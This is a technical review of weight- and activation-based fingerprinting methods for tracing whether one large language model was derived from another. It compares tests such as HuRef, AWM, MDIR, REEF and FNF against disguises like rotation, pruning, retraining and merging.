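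In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) compare models using only their gate matrices. They divide the 128 largest singular values of each layer's gate matrix by their total, which gives shares s₁, s₂ and so on. They then compute exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ), which is roughly the number of directions that matter. Four equal singular values give 4, while singular values of 4, 4, 1 and 1 give about 3.3. Averaging the results within eight groups of neighbouring layers reduces each model to eight numbers. The score for two models is the squared Pearson correlation between their eight numbers.

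In the main comparison, nine pairs of related models scored at least 0.97, and six pairs involving pruning, quantisation or further training scored at least 0.91. The highest score among 14 unrelated pairs was 0.23. Oddly, an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored lower against the original (0.911) than the 4-bit version did (0.926), although 8-bit rounding changes the weights less.

Reordering the hidden units and rotating the stream turn G into PGRᵀ, which has the same singular values. Changing the gains can change the singular values, because the method uses the stored gate matrix without multiplying the gains in. For example, a gate matrix that is the 2 × 2 identity, with gains of 1, has two equal singular values, which give a result of 2. If the gains become (10, 0.1), the stored matrix has 0.1 and 10 on its diagonal, and the result drops to about 1.06. Multiplying the gains back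 in restores the identity matrix. He and colleagues' fingerprint therefore has the same weakness and remedy as HuRef's products.

The correction does not address how little information eight numbers hold. Two unrelated sets of eight random numbers have an average squared correlation of 1/7, or about 0.14, and singular values that change smoothly from layer to layer could agree more often than random numbers do. Squaring the correlation also gives a perfect score to two curves when one rises with depth and the other falls in the same way. Each of the 14 unrelated pairs matches models from different families, so these pairs do not show how the method would score two models that one developer trained separately by the same recipe. That was the difficult case for the standard-deviation curves in the Pangu dispute.

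### Matching units and coordinates

An examiner who recovers the rearrangement can compare the weights themselves instead of a summary. If hidden units were reordered, an assignment algorithm can match them by finding the pairing with the highest total similarity. In the three-unit network from earlier, the correct pairing between the source and a reordered copy has a total cosine similarity of 3 across the incoming weights, while the best wrong pairing reaches only 1.28. The file-order test used the same kind of pairing but discarded the cosines. Here the examiner compares them with the cosines from the best pairing between unrelated models, because choosing the best pairing raises the cosines even when the models are unrelated.

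This works only if both models use the same coordinates for the stream. Rotating the stream rotates every row of G and U, which brings the cosine between a unit and its true counterpart close to 0. The examiner must therefore first recover the change to the stream.

*AWM*, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, starts with the embedding. (Boyi Zeng is the first author of both HuRef and AWM.) It goes through these steps:

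1. Keep the embedding rows for tokens that both models have. Each column then holds one stream coordinate's values across those tokens.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every column of one embedding and every column of the other.
3. Pair the columns one to one so that the cosines, ignoring their signs, have the largest possible total. A negative cosine for a pair means that the coordinate has changed sign.
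4. Apply this reordering and these sign changes to the source's query and key matrices.
5. Compare the matrices layer by layer with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA), and average the results.

The last step has to allow for rotated queries and keys. For each model, CKA forms the table QᵀQ, which holds the dot products between the columns of the query matrix Q. It then centres the two tables and takes the cosine similarity between them. If a rotation A turns Q into AQ, the table becomes QᵀAᵀAQ, which equals QᵀQ. *AttnDiff* (2026) gives a short general proof along these lines.

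Ordinary CKA overstates the similarity of unrelated matrices because the diagonal of QᵀQ consists of sums of squares, which are always positive. For two square matrices of independent random numbers, it averages about 0.5. AWM uses a corrected version that averages about 0 for unrelated matrices. When Zhang and Goldstein tested REEF, a method that applies CKA to activations, it gave scores above 0.9 to some pairs of layers from Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, even though the two models have no known common origin.

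AWM scored perfectly on 60 derived and 90 independent pairs, and each comparison took under 30 seconds on one Nvidia 3090 graphics card. But it allows only for scaling, reordering and sign flips of the embedding, on the grounds that normalisation generally blocks other changes. SliceGPT proves that normalisation doesn't block rotations once the gains are merged into the next matrices. A general rotation mixes the embedding's columns, so there are no true column matches for AWM to find. AWM also needs the gain correction before its last step, because new gains rescale the columns of Q and K.

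### Recovering a rotation from the embeddings

Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, can estimate a general rotation. If the disguised embedding is E′ = ERᵀ, then

E′ᵀE = REᵀE.

EᵀE is a symmetric matrix that stretches or shrinks vectors along perpendicular directions without reversing any of them. The polar decomposition writes a matrix as the product of a rotation and a matrix of this kind, so the rotation part of E′ᵀE is R. If further training has shifted the embedding, the same calculation gives the rotation that brings E as close as possible to E′. The gains do not affect this calculation, because the model applies them only after the embedding.

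Zhang and Goldstein then check whether the estimated rotation is close to a permutation matrix, as it should be if the stream is in its original order or has only been reordered. An assignment algorithm chooses one entry from each row and column to make their total as large as possible, and that total is the score. A perfect match between models with n coordinates scores n.

To obtain a p-value, they assume that the estimated rotation for unrelated models is equally likely to be any rotation. The chance that a particular permutation scores c or more is then about exp(−c²/2). There are n! permutations and the algorithm picks the best one, so they multiply by n!:

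p ≤ n! × exp(−c²/2).

For a model with 896 coordinates, this bound drops below 1 only when the score exceeds about 102. It then falls very fast, and a score of 180 gives a p-value of around 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

Replacing a model's tokenizer and embedding table does not hide its origin for long. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Zhang and Goldstein discarded the embeddings, switched to another tokenizer, set the new embeddings to zero and trained the whole model further. After 1.64 billion tokens, the score against the original was 94.5, which was not significant. After 3.28 billion, it was 179.6, and the method matched 828 of the 896 coordinates correctly. By 4.82 billion, it matched all of them. The new embeddings inherited no values, but they had to work with the inherited attention and feed-forward layers, so training pushed them into the old coordinates.

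Adding noise works no better. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embedding weights themselves to Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the score stayed at 99.8% of its maximum, but the model's accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, barely better than guessing.

Another experiment tested whether training data alone could produce a match, using four models with 291 million weights each, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. Embeddings matched clearly between models with the same seed. Models with different seeds gave no significant p-values even when trained on the same data, although their attention matrices showed some similar block patterns.

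The p-values are less exact than they look. Zhang and Goldstein prove that the estimated rotation is uniformly random if one of the embeddings consists of independent Gaussian numbers, as in a model before training. Some training algorithms treat all rotations of the stream alike, so they would preserve this randomness. AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, does not treat them alike, because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Zhang and Goldstein argue that training still mostly respects the symmetry, and their controls support this. On their benchmark, any threshold between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ would have given the same verdicts, so the p-values did not need to be exact. In a dispute, it would be safer to cite the score and the controls than to present 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ as a literal probability.

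### When a fitted rotation is evidence

Zhu and colleagues also tried to undo a rotation by finding the one that brought a weight matrix from one model closest to the corresponding matrix in another. They concluded that the approach was unreliable because it aligned both derived and independent models, whether they fitted the rotation to weights or to activations.

One would expect their result from fitting so many free parameters. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has nearly 8.4 million free parameters, while a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has only 16.8 million entries. Two such matrices of independent random numbers have a cosine similarity near 0, but the best rotation raises it to about 0.75. For random embeddings of 32,000 tokens, a rotation of the same size has to fit 131 million numbers, and the cosine similarity reaches only about 0.3. Trained embeddings could score higher without any copying,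 since models trained on similar text may arrange related words in similar ways.

MDIR's main test avoids this problem because it checks whether the fitted rotation is nearly a permutation, not how close the fit is. A rotation fitted to unrelated models would not be expected to be nearly a permutation. The two findings are therefore compatible, but only for copies whose coordinates someone has reordered or left alone. If the true rotation is general, the estimate should not resemble a permutation even for an exact copy. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that in that case a high p-value from the embeddings cannot rule out a common origin.

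The examiner then needs evidence from weights that were not used in the fit. A disguised model has a single R for its whole stream, so a rotation estimated from the embeddings should also align the attention and feed-forward matrices, which it should not do for unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein's procedure for individual layers uses the estimated rotation to undo the change to the stream, then looks for a permutation in the resulting query, key, value and up matrices. Their equations omit the gains, so the examiner would have to multiply those in first.

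There is less evidence for this part of the method. Zhang and Goldstein ran two experiments on deliberate evasion, using noise and a new tokenizer but not a general rotation. They warn that some combinations of changes might escape detection, and that they cannot guarantee recovering a general invertible change to the values.

### Two matchings that should agree

Zhu and colleagues' own solution relies on the fact that anyone who reorders the rows of G in a gated layer has to reorder the rows of U in the same way. It does not require the examiner to find the rotation.

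The test has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and record every hidden unit's gate value (its entry in Gx) and up value (its entry in Ux) at each token.
2. Pair the units of the two models by the cosine similarity of their gate values, using an assignment algorithm.
3. Pair them again from scratch, using only the up values.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two pairings and convert it into a number between 0 and 1, as in the file-order test.
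5. Combine the results from all layers with Fisher's method.

Rotations and new gains don't change the gate values because they cancel when the gate matrix multiplies the layer's input. The input to the disguised layer is diag(γ′)Rx̂, where x̂ is the source's normalised vector, and its gate matrix is PG diag(γ)Rᵀ diag(1/γ′). Their product is PG diag(γ)x̂, which contains the source's gate values in a different order.

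Suppose a layer has four hidden units. The table shows which of the suspect's units each source unit pairs with, first for a reordered copy and then for an independent model:

| Source unit | Copy, by gate values | Copy, by up values | Independent, by gate values | Independent, by up values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

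The squared differences between the copy's pairing and the order 1, 2, 3, 4 are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 10. The correlation is therefore 1 − 60/60 = 0, and the file-order test does not detect the copy. But the copy's two pairings are identical, so their correlation is 1. Only one of the 24 possible pairings agrees that well with a given one, so the result is 1/24, or about 0.04. For the independent model, the squared differences between the two pairings add up to 14, so the correlation is −0.4. Nineteen of the 24 pairings would agree at least that well, so the result is 19/24, or about 0.79.

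When each layer has thousands of units, the output for a real copy can be extremely small. It was at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for all 69 derived pairs of Llama-7B models and for the three disguised models that HuRef's uncorrected products missed.

The published test has one gap. Changing the sign of both a unit's row in U and its column in D leaves a gated layer's output the same but changes the sign of the unit's up values. The cosine between the unit and its true counterpart is then −1, so the algorithm avoids pairing the two. Ignoring the sign of the cosine when pairing by up values, as AWM does for embedding columns, would close the gap.

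### Why the output only behaves like a p-value

The file-order test gives exact p-values because shuffling one model's hidden units shows what chance would produce. Shuffling cannot provide this baseline for the two-matching test because it moves each unit's gate and up values together. Both matchings change in the same way, so they agree exactly as well as before.

Independent models could in principle have pairings that agree, because training adjusts a unit's gate and up rows together. If some units in each model had distinctive gate and up values on punctuation, for example, both pairings might match those units across the models even though the models share no weights. No theorem rules this out, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether exact guarantees are possible.

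Instead, they checked how the test behaves on models known to be independent. True p-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the results for the 141 independent Llama-7B pairs came close to doing so, both for single layers and for whole models. These pairs provide far fewer than 141 separate comparisons, though, because the 21 models descend from six base models. Six bases make only 15 different pairs, and fine-tunes of the same two bases largely repeat the same comparison. The check supports treating 0.01 as roughly a one-in-a-hundred result. It cannot show that independent models would produce an output of 10⁻³⁰⁰ with that probability, because testing this would require more models than anyone could feasibly collect.

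The two OLMo models provide a stricter control, because only their random starting weights and the order of their data differed. The two-matching test gave 0.809 after 100 million tokens of training, 0.443 after 1 billion, 0.343 after 10 billion and 0.027 after 18 billion. None of these values would be alarming alone, but they fall at every step, which would happen by chance once in 24 tries if the four results were unrelated. Because 18 billion tokens is a small fraction of a modern training run, the control should be repeated on fully trained models to show whether the last value was chance or the start of a trend. The fully trained Llama-7B pairs offer some reassurance because they show no such drift, but their training data differed.

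### Retraining layers to escape the test

Zhu and colleagues could not list every possible disguise, so they tried to erase the evidence by retraining. They gave one feed-forward layer of Vicuna new random weights and trained it for 10,000 steps to imitate the original layer's outputs on random inputs. The new first layer had twice as many hidden units as the original. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers and compared each retrained layer with the corresponding layer of Llama 2-7B.

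All 32 comparisons still indicated a common origin. The output was below 10⁻³²⁰ for 30 of the layers (about 10⁻⁴⁷⁹ for the first) and 10⁻¹⁷⁴ for the last layer. The weakest result was about 10⁻²⁶, for layer 31, where the retraining had largely failed. Its final error was 2.3, compared with 0.012 or less for every other layer.

This suggests that a gated layer's function largely determines its hidden units, as the uniqueness theorems show for simpler networks. A new layer that learns the same function ends up with units that behave like the old ones. The retrained layer started from its own random weights, so none of its numbers came from Vicuna, yet the test flagged it. Strictly, then, the test detects that two layers compute the same function through corresponding units, whether or not the weights were copied. In practice, imitating a layer this closely requires access to it, and the rest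 of the model in this experiment still had Vicuna's weights.

The same effect lets the test work on models without gated layers. Zhu and colleagues trained a gated layer to imitate the first feed-forward layer of each model, then compared the two imitations. The test gave 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tune of it, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its independent predecessor.

### Choosing a test

Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to which test will withstand a disguise. Zhang and Goldstein compared five methods on LeaFBench, the benchmark that Shao and colleagues published with their survey. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derived pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, and the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is 1%:

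| Method | AUC | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient statistics | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| REEF | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| Standard deviations by layer | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| MDIR | 1.000 | 100% |

Zhang and Goldstein note that none of the models in LeaFBench has rearranged queries, keys or values. The fourth method, the one from the Pangu dispute, did poorly in Chen and colleagues' tests, so its near-perfect score here reflects the benchmark's choice of pairs more than the method's quality. On AWM's 150 pairs, which include more heavily retrained models, HuRef's AUC was 0.957.

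A better reason to start with the weights is that comparing them can take little computation. AWM and the embedding step of MDIR need only a few matrices and do not run either model. If MDIR finds a match, it also lists which coordinates in the two models correspond, and others can check that list directly. Liu and colleagues consider weight fingerprints typically weak after merging or distillation, so either of these could explain a negative result, as could independence or a clever disguise.

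If these tests find nothing, the examiner should run the two-matching test, since it withstands rotations and new gains together. It requires enough memory to run both models, and it needs an extra training step if the models' feed-forward layers are not gated. The corrected HuRef products are a useful second check because they use the attention matrices, which the two-matching test does not compare. In StripedHyena's first block, for example, the gate and up matrices look unrelated to Mistral-7B's, but the query, key and value matrices appear to be inherited.

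## Copies that were trained further, pruned, enlarged or merged

Reordering or rotating a model's weights doesn't change its outputs. Most descendants of published models do produce different outputs from the source, because someone trained them further, removed parts, added parts or merged several models. An examiner therefore can't expect any quantity to match exactly, and has to work out how much of the source is still recognisable and in which parts of the suspect model.

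### Why fine-tuned weights stay close to the source

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compared Llama 2-7B with six of its fine-tunes. They computed the plain cosine similarity of all the weights, joined into one long list, and the cosine similarity of HuRef's products for the last two layers:

| Fine-tune of Llama 2-7B | Tokens of further training | All weights | HuRef's products |
|---|---|---|---|
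| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.9979 | 0.9952 |
| Vicuna | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.9949 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.0250 | 0.9994 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.0127 | 0.4996 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.0105 | 0.2550 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.0098 | 0.2257 |

A cosine similarity of 0.9985 means that Vicuna's weights moved by about 5% of their overall size, assuming fine-tuning left that size unchanged. Unrelated weights would differ by about 141%. The finance model moved slightly further than Vicuna after training on a small fraction of the text, so the number of tokens alone is a poor predictor of how far the weights move.

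Zhang and Goldstein explain why even long training tends not to change how a model's weights are arranged. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Moving along a symmetry doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Suppose a model's output depends on two weights, a and b, only through a² + b². Then (3, 4) and (4, 3) compute the same function. The gradient at (3, 4) points along the line from zero through (3, 4), so gradient descent can reach (6, 8) or (1.5, 2) but never (4, 3). Anyone who finds the weights at (6, 8) can tell which line they started on.

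In a transformer, the corresponding directions are rotations of the residual stream. Fine-tuning changes what the model computes, but nothing in the process pushes the coordinates to rotate. Two independent models therefore start at unrelated rotations and stay there. The argument is not exact for AdamW, because its first step changes both weights by about the same amount. A step from (3, 4) to (4, 5), for instance, turns the line by about 2 degrees. Even so, Zhang and Goldstein report very strong matches after training with AdamW on trillions more tokens.

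HuRef's products barely changed at WizardMath, so the collapse of the plain cosine there needs another explanation. The weights may have been misaligned in the comparison. When all the weights are joined into one list, a single extra token adds a row to the embedding matrix and shifts every later number. Chinese-Llama-2 has an expanded vocabulary, and *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes adding four special tokens for filling gaps in code. Comparing the models one matrix at a time would avoid the problem. Zhu and colleagues' file-order test does this, and it gave its lowest possible p-value for both Code Llama and Llemma. Two unrelated rows of 4,096 random numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so the test would have had almost nothing to detect if the true similarity had been only 0.01.

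### Long training, high learning rates and smaller changes

Llemma is the usual example of a heavily retrained model, but published accounts disagree about how much further training it had. Rozière and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B on 500 billion tokens to make Code Llama. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) then trained the 7-billion-weight Code Llama on 200 billion more to make Llemma. The total is 700 billion tokens, or 35% of the 2 trillion used to train Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues give 750 billion, which is too high, perhaps because it includes the 50 billion tokens used for the separate 34-billion-weight Llemma.

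Even 700 billion is probably slightly too high. Azerbayev and colleagues planned 48,000 training steps of 4 million tokens each but stopped at 42,000 because of numerical errors, so they trained on 168 billion tokens. Code Llama also had a short stage of training on long texts, with 3,000 steps of 2 million tokens each. Adding up the steps gives about 674 billion tokens.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, matters as much as the number of tokens. Developers usually lower it for fine-tuning, but Rozière and colleagues got their best results by keeping Llama 2's original rate, 0.0003 for the 7-billion-weight model. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so if the steps pointed in random directions, the total movement would grow with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. This rough estimate, which ignores the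 gradual lowering of the rate during training, gives about 0.11 for Code Llama's main stage of 125,000 steps and about 0.0011 for the long-text stage, which used a rate of 0.00002. The main stage could therefore move the weights about a hundred times as far. AdamW also reduces the size of every weight slightly at each step, so a long run at a high rate gradually shrinks the inherited values.

This affects some tests much more than others. HuRef's products scored 0.23 for Llemma, not far above the 0.13 that Zhu and colleagues found for one independent model. A test of whether hidden units still correspond is affected less, because a unit can change considerably and still resemble its original version more than it resembles any of the other 11,007 units.

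Many fine-tunes use low-rank updates, which change a matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If the maker merges the update into W, an examiner can still detect it by subtracting the source's matrix from the suspect's. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an update of rank 8, the difference will have at most eight singular values above rounding error, while the difference between two independent matrices would normally have 4,096. Such a low-rank difference is very strong evidence that the suspect descends from the source, even if the update is large, because low rank limits the number of directions that change, not the size of the change.

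Quantisation adds a small error to almost every weight. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve and a 4-bit format spreads its 16 levels evenly over three standard deviations on each side of zero. The levels are 0.4 standard deviations apart, so the typical rounding error is 0.4/√12 standard deviations, or about 12% of a typical weight. The cosine similarity between the quantised and original weights is about 0.993. With 8 bits, the error falls to about 0.7%.

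### Tracing a pruned model block by block

Pruning can remove individual weights, whole hidden units or whole blocks. Removing individual weights means setting them to zero, usually starting with the smallest. If the weights follow a bell curve, zeroing the smaller half leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the original, because the larger half accounts for 93% of the sum of the squared weights. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.956 to 0.962 for three models pruned weight by weight.

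Removing units or blocks changes the shapes and numbering of the matrices, so the examiner no longer knows which parts to compare. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran their two-matching test on every block of one model against every block of the other, which works even if the models have different widths. Llama 3.2-3B has 28 blocks and Llama 3.1-8B has 32, which makes 896 comparisons. They counted an output below 0.0001 as a match. If the output behaves like a p-value, chance alone would produce about 0.09 matches across all 896 comparisons.

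Every block of the smaller model matched exactly one block of the larger:

| Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1–10 |
| 11–15 | 12–16 |
| 16–20 | 18–22 |
| 21–25 | 24–28 |
| 26–28 | 30–32 |

Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger 8B model had no match in the smaller one. The other blocks matched in order, and the unmatched blocks are exactly six apart, which fits deliberate removal at regular intervals. The pattern would also fit if someone had enlarged the smaller model by inserting four new blocks. The matches alone don't show which model came from the other, but Meta has stated that it pruned the 8B model.

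The 16 blocks of the pruned model Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth match the first 15 blocks and the last block of Llama 3.1-8B. Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, also pruned, matches Llama 2-7B in all 32 blocks, although its makers cut the residual stream from 4,096 coordinates to 2,560 and the hidden units from 11,008 to 6,912.

A block with no match may still have been copied. Thirteen of Llama 3.2-1B's 16 blocks matched blocks in Llama 3.1-8B. Blocks 7 to 11 came from every third block (9, 12, 15, 18 and 21), and the last two came from blocks 31 and 32. Blocks 12, 13 and 14 had no match. They probably came from blocks 24, 27 and 30, which would continue the pattern, and then changed too much during retraining for the test to detect the match. Block 11 of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B also had no match. The blocks on either side of it match blocks 12 and 16 of Llama 2-7B, so it most likely came from block 13, 14 or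 15.

The same approach can work on single matrices. For StripedHyena-Nous-7B and Mistral-7B, Zhu and colleagues applied the file-order test to the embedding and to each matrix of the first block:

| Matrix | P-value |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Query | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
| Key | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Value | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
| Attention output | 0.010 |
| Gate | 0.517 |
| Up | 0.716 |
| Down | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

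The attention output matrix is a borderline case, because at least one of eight independent tests would give a p-value of 0.01 or lower by chance about 8% of the time. The result for the feed-forward layer is odd. The down matrix takes as input the hidden units that the gate and up matrices produce, so one would expect a developer to keep or replace all three together. Zhu and colleagues offer no explanation, and this part of the result deserves a second test before anyone relies on it.

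### Enlarged models and mixtures of experts

The simplest way to enlarge a model is to repeat some of its blocks. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes SOLAR-10.7B as a version of Mistral-7B deepened from 32 blocks to 48. Upstage, the company later accused over Solar Open 100B, made SOLAR-10.7B and disclosed its source. It took two copies of the 32 blocks, dropped the last eight from one copy and the first eight from the other, and joined what remained. It then trained the result further, because running blocks twice changes the model's outputs.

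A block-by-block comparison should therefore match each of Mistral's blocks 1 to 8 and 25 to 32 to one block of SOLAR, and each of blocks 9 to 24 to two. For example, block 9 should match SOLAR's blocks 9 and 25. An independently trained model should not contain such pairs of matching blocks, so an examiner could detect this kind of enlargement without the source model by comparing the suspect's blocks with one another.

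Someone can also add blocks without changing the outputs at first. If a new block's attention output and down matrices are all zeros, the block adds nothing to the residual stream until further training changes those matrices. The new blocks would have no match in the source, but the blocks around them would.

Upcycling a model into a mixture of experts copies its feed-forward layers instead of whole blocks. The copies, called experts, then specialise during further training, according to the survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026). The examiner should compare every expert with the source's feed-forward layer in the same block, and the attention matrices with those of the source. If the developer divided the original layer among the experts, each expert should match a different group of that layer's hidden units.

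Evidence can also come from the suspect model alone. Experts that started from separate random weights should not have matching hidden units, whereas experts copied from one layer should. Comparing hidden units in this way would have been more informative in the Pangu dispute than the standard deviations of whole matrices.

### Finding the parts of a merge

Merging models by averaging their weights normally requires models that descend from the same base, because averaging unrelated hidden units would destroy what each model had learned. The shared base also makes the result hard to interpret.

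EvoLLM-JP-7B is a merge of Shisa-gamma-7B, WizardMath-7B-1.1 and Abel-7B-002. Zhang and colleagues found plain cosine similarities of 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989 between the merge and its three sources. But all three sources are fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, and the comparison did not include a Mistral fine-tune from outside the merge, which could score nearly as high. The results therefore show that the method can detect membership of the Mistral family, but not that it can identify which models were merged.

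An examiner who has the base model can subtract it first. Suppose the base has weights (5, 5, 5, 5) and three fine-tunes have the following weights:

| Model | Weights | Cosine with the merge | Cosine after subtracting the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 5, 5, 5) | 0.995 | 0.45 |
| B | (5, 7, 5, 5) | 0.995 | 0.89 |
| C | (5, 5, 6, 5) | 0.990 | 0 |

The merge is the average of A and B, (5.5, 6, 5, 5). Its raw weights are almost as similar to C as they are to A and B. Subtracting the base, (5, 5, 5, 5), leaves (0.5, 1, 0, 0), which is half of A's change plus half of B's, with nothing from C. In a real model the changes would overlap somewhat, so the examiner would estimate all the shares together by least squares.

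### REEF and centred kernel alignment

When further training and a new architecture make the weights hard to compare, an examiner can compare activations, the values that the models compute on the same texts. REEF does this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *AWM* applies to weights. Let X hold the source's activations at one layer, with a row for each of m texts, and let Y hold the suspect's. Then

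CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y)),

where HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (m − 1)². The table K_X = XXᵀ holds the dot products between the source's activations for every pair of texts, and K_Y does the same for the suspect. H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The result is the cosine similarity between the two centred tables.

Both tables have m rows and m columns, however wide the models are. Suppose the source has two coordinates, with activations (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) on three texts. Removing the second coordinate gives a suspect with activations 2, −1 and −1. CKA is 36/√(40 × 36), or about 0.95, even though the suspect has only half the coordinates. Rotating the stream does not change the score. New normalisation gains do not change it either, if the examiner reads the stream before the gains are applied.

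Zhang and colleagues used 200 questions with answers from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and mostly compared layer 18. All six fine-tunes of Llama 2-7B scored above 0.99, including Llemma at 0.9962. Six pruned Sheared-LLaMA models scored at least 0.9278. Scores remained high after the researchers removed up to 90% of a model's weights, although perplexity at such extremes was so high that the models would be of little use. Fine-tuning a model specifically to lower its score ruined its language ability. On average over all pairs of layers, models derived from Llama 2-7B scored 0.96 and unrelated models scored 0.24.

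REEF's scores for FuseLLM-7B raise doubts about what a high score means. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama 2-7B and was trained on the combined predictions of Llama 2-7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with Llama 2's and close to zero with the other two models', so those two contributed only through their outputs. REEF still gave FuseLLM scores of 0.6713 against OpenLLaMA and 0.6200 against MPT, and Zhang and colleagues count both as successful identifications.

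CKA is the cosine of an angle, so FuseLLM's scores against Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA limit what those two models can score against each other. FuseLLM's table is 1.6 degrees from Llama 2's (a score of 0.9996) and 47.8 degrees from OpenLLaMA's (a score of 0.67). On the same texts and layer, Llama 2's table must therefore be between 46.2 and 49.4 degrees from OpenLLaMA's, giving a score between 0.65 and 0.69. Since Llama 2 would have nearly the same score as FuseLLM without any merging, the 0.67 is not evidence that FuseLLM learned from OpenLLaMA. The scores for a related model, FuseChat-7B, are even less useful, because they match those of three Sheared-LLaMA models to four decimal places and look like a copying error.

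The number of texts also affects the score. If two unrelated models' activations vary equally in d random directions, ordinary CKA averages about d/(d + m) over m texts. With d = 50, it would be 0.20 for 200 texts but 0.83 for ten. Zhang and colleagues found that scores for unrelated models fell as they added texts, before levelling off. Scores also depend on which texts are used. The gap between derived and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements. A score therefore needs a baseline from unrelated models on the same texts, and REEF's 0.24 is not a suitable baseline for every experiment.

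### Functional Network Fingerprint

Functional Network Fingerprint, or FNF, borrows a method from brain imaging that looks for regions that are active together. Liu, Ning and colleagues ran two models on ten passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the output of a block at every token. The method then has four steps:

1. Use independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, to find 64 groups of coordinates in each model that tend to be active together.
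2. Average the values in each group, which gives one number per token and so a curve over the passage.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between every curve from one model and every curve from the other, and average it over the passages.
4. Take the largest of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 averages as the score.

They treat scores above 0.5 as strong. They also computed CKA for the same pairs:

| Pair | Relationship | CKA | FNF |
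|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B-chat and Llemma | Both from Llama 2 | 0.970 | 0.833 |
| Llama 2-7B-chat and Vicuna | Both from Llama 2 | 0.740 | 0.596 |
| Llama 2-7B-chat and a version with half its weights removed | Pruned | 0.277 | 0.501 |
| Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B | Enlarged | 0.323 | 0.574 |
| Mistral-7B and Mistral-11B | Enlarged | 0.992 | 0.582 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B | Same developer | 0.796 | 0.575 |
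| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | Same developer | 0.799 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same developer | 0.683 | 0.465 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3-8B | Different developers | 0.794 | 0.377 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3-8B | Different developers | 0.907 | 0.322 |
| Llama 2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | Different developers | 0.416 | 0.206 |

CKA did much worse here than in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The unrelated models ChatGLM2 and Llama 3 scored higher than Llama 2-7B-chat and Vicuna, which share a parent. If Liu and colleagues used only ten passages for CKA as well, the small sample could explain the unrelated models' high scores. CKA missed only one of the two enlarged versions of Mistral, SOLAR. Liu and colleagues say it missed both, but they report a score of 0.992 for Mistral-11B.

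FNF separates the derived pairs in this table from pairs by different developers, but not from other pairs by the same developer. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.537, higher than Llama 2-7B-chat and its pruned version. Liu and colleagues consider this a success because they want to recognise model families. It is a weakness for tracing inherited weights, because one developer's shared data, tokenizer or training method could raise the score. The layer-by-layer standard deviations had the same weakness.

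Taking the largest of 4,096 correlations adds to the problem. Every language model must track features such as line breaks and the ends of sentences, and a single pair of groups that responds to them in both models is enough for a high score. The method does not calculate how high the best pair would score by chance. An FNF score of 0.55 is a reason to compare the weights, if they are available, but it cannot show that anyone copied them.

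### Separating a shared start from shared data

The main controls for REEF and FNF are OpenLLaMA and Amber, which differ from Llama 2 in both training data and initial weights. A low score could therefore reflect the different data rather than the different initial weights. A better control would use models trained on the same data from different random weights, as Zhang and Goldstein's experiment with two seeds and two datasets does, and as Zhu and colleagues' pair of OLMo models does. Running REEF and FNF on those models would show how much each score depends on data alone.

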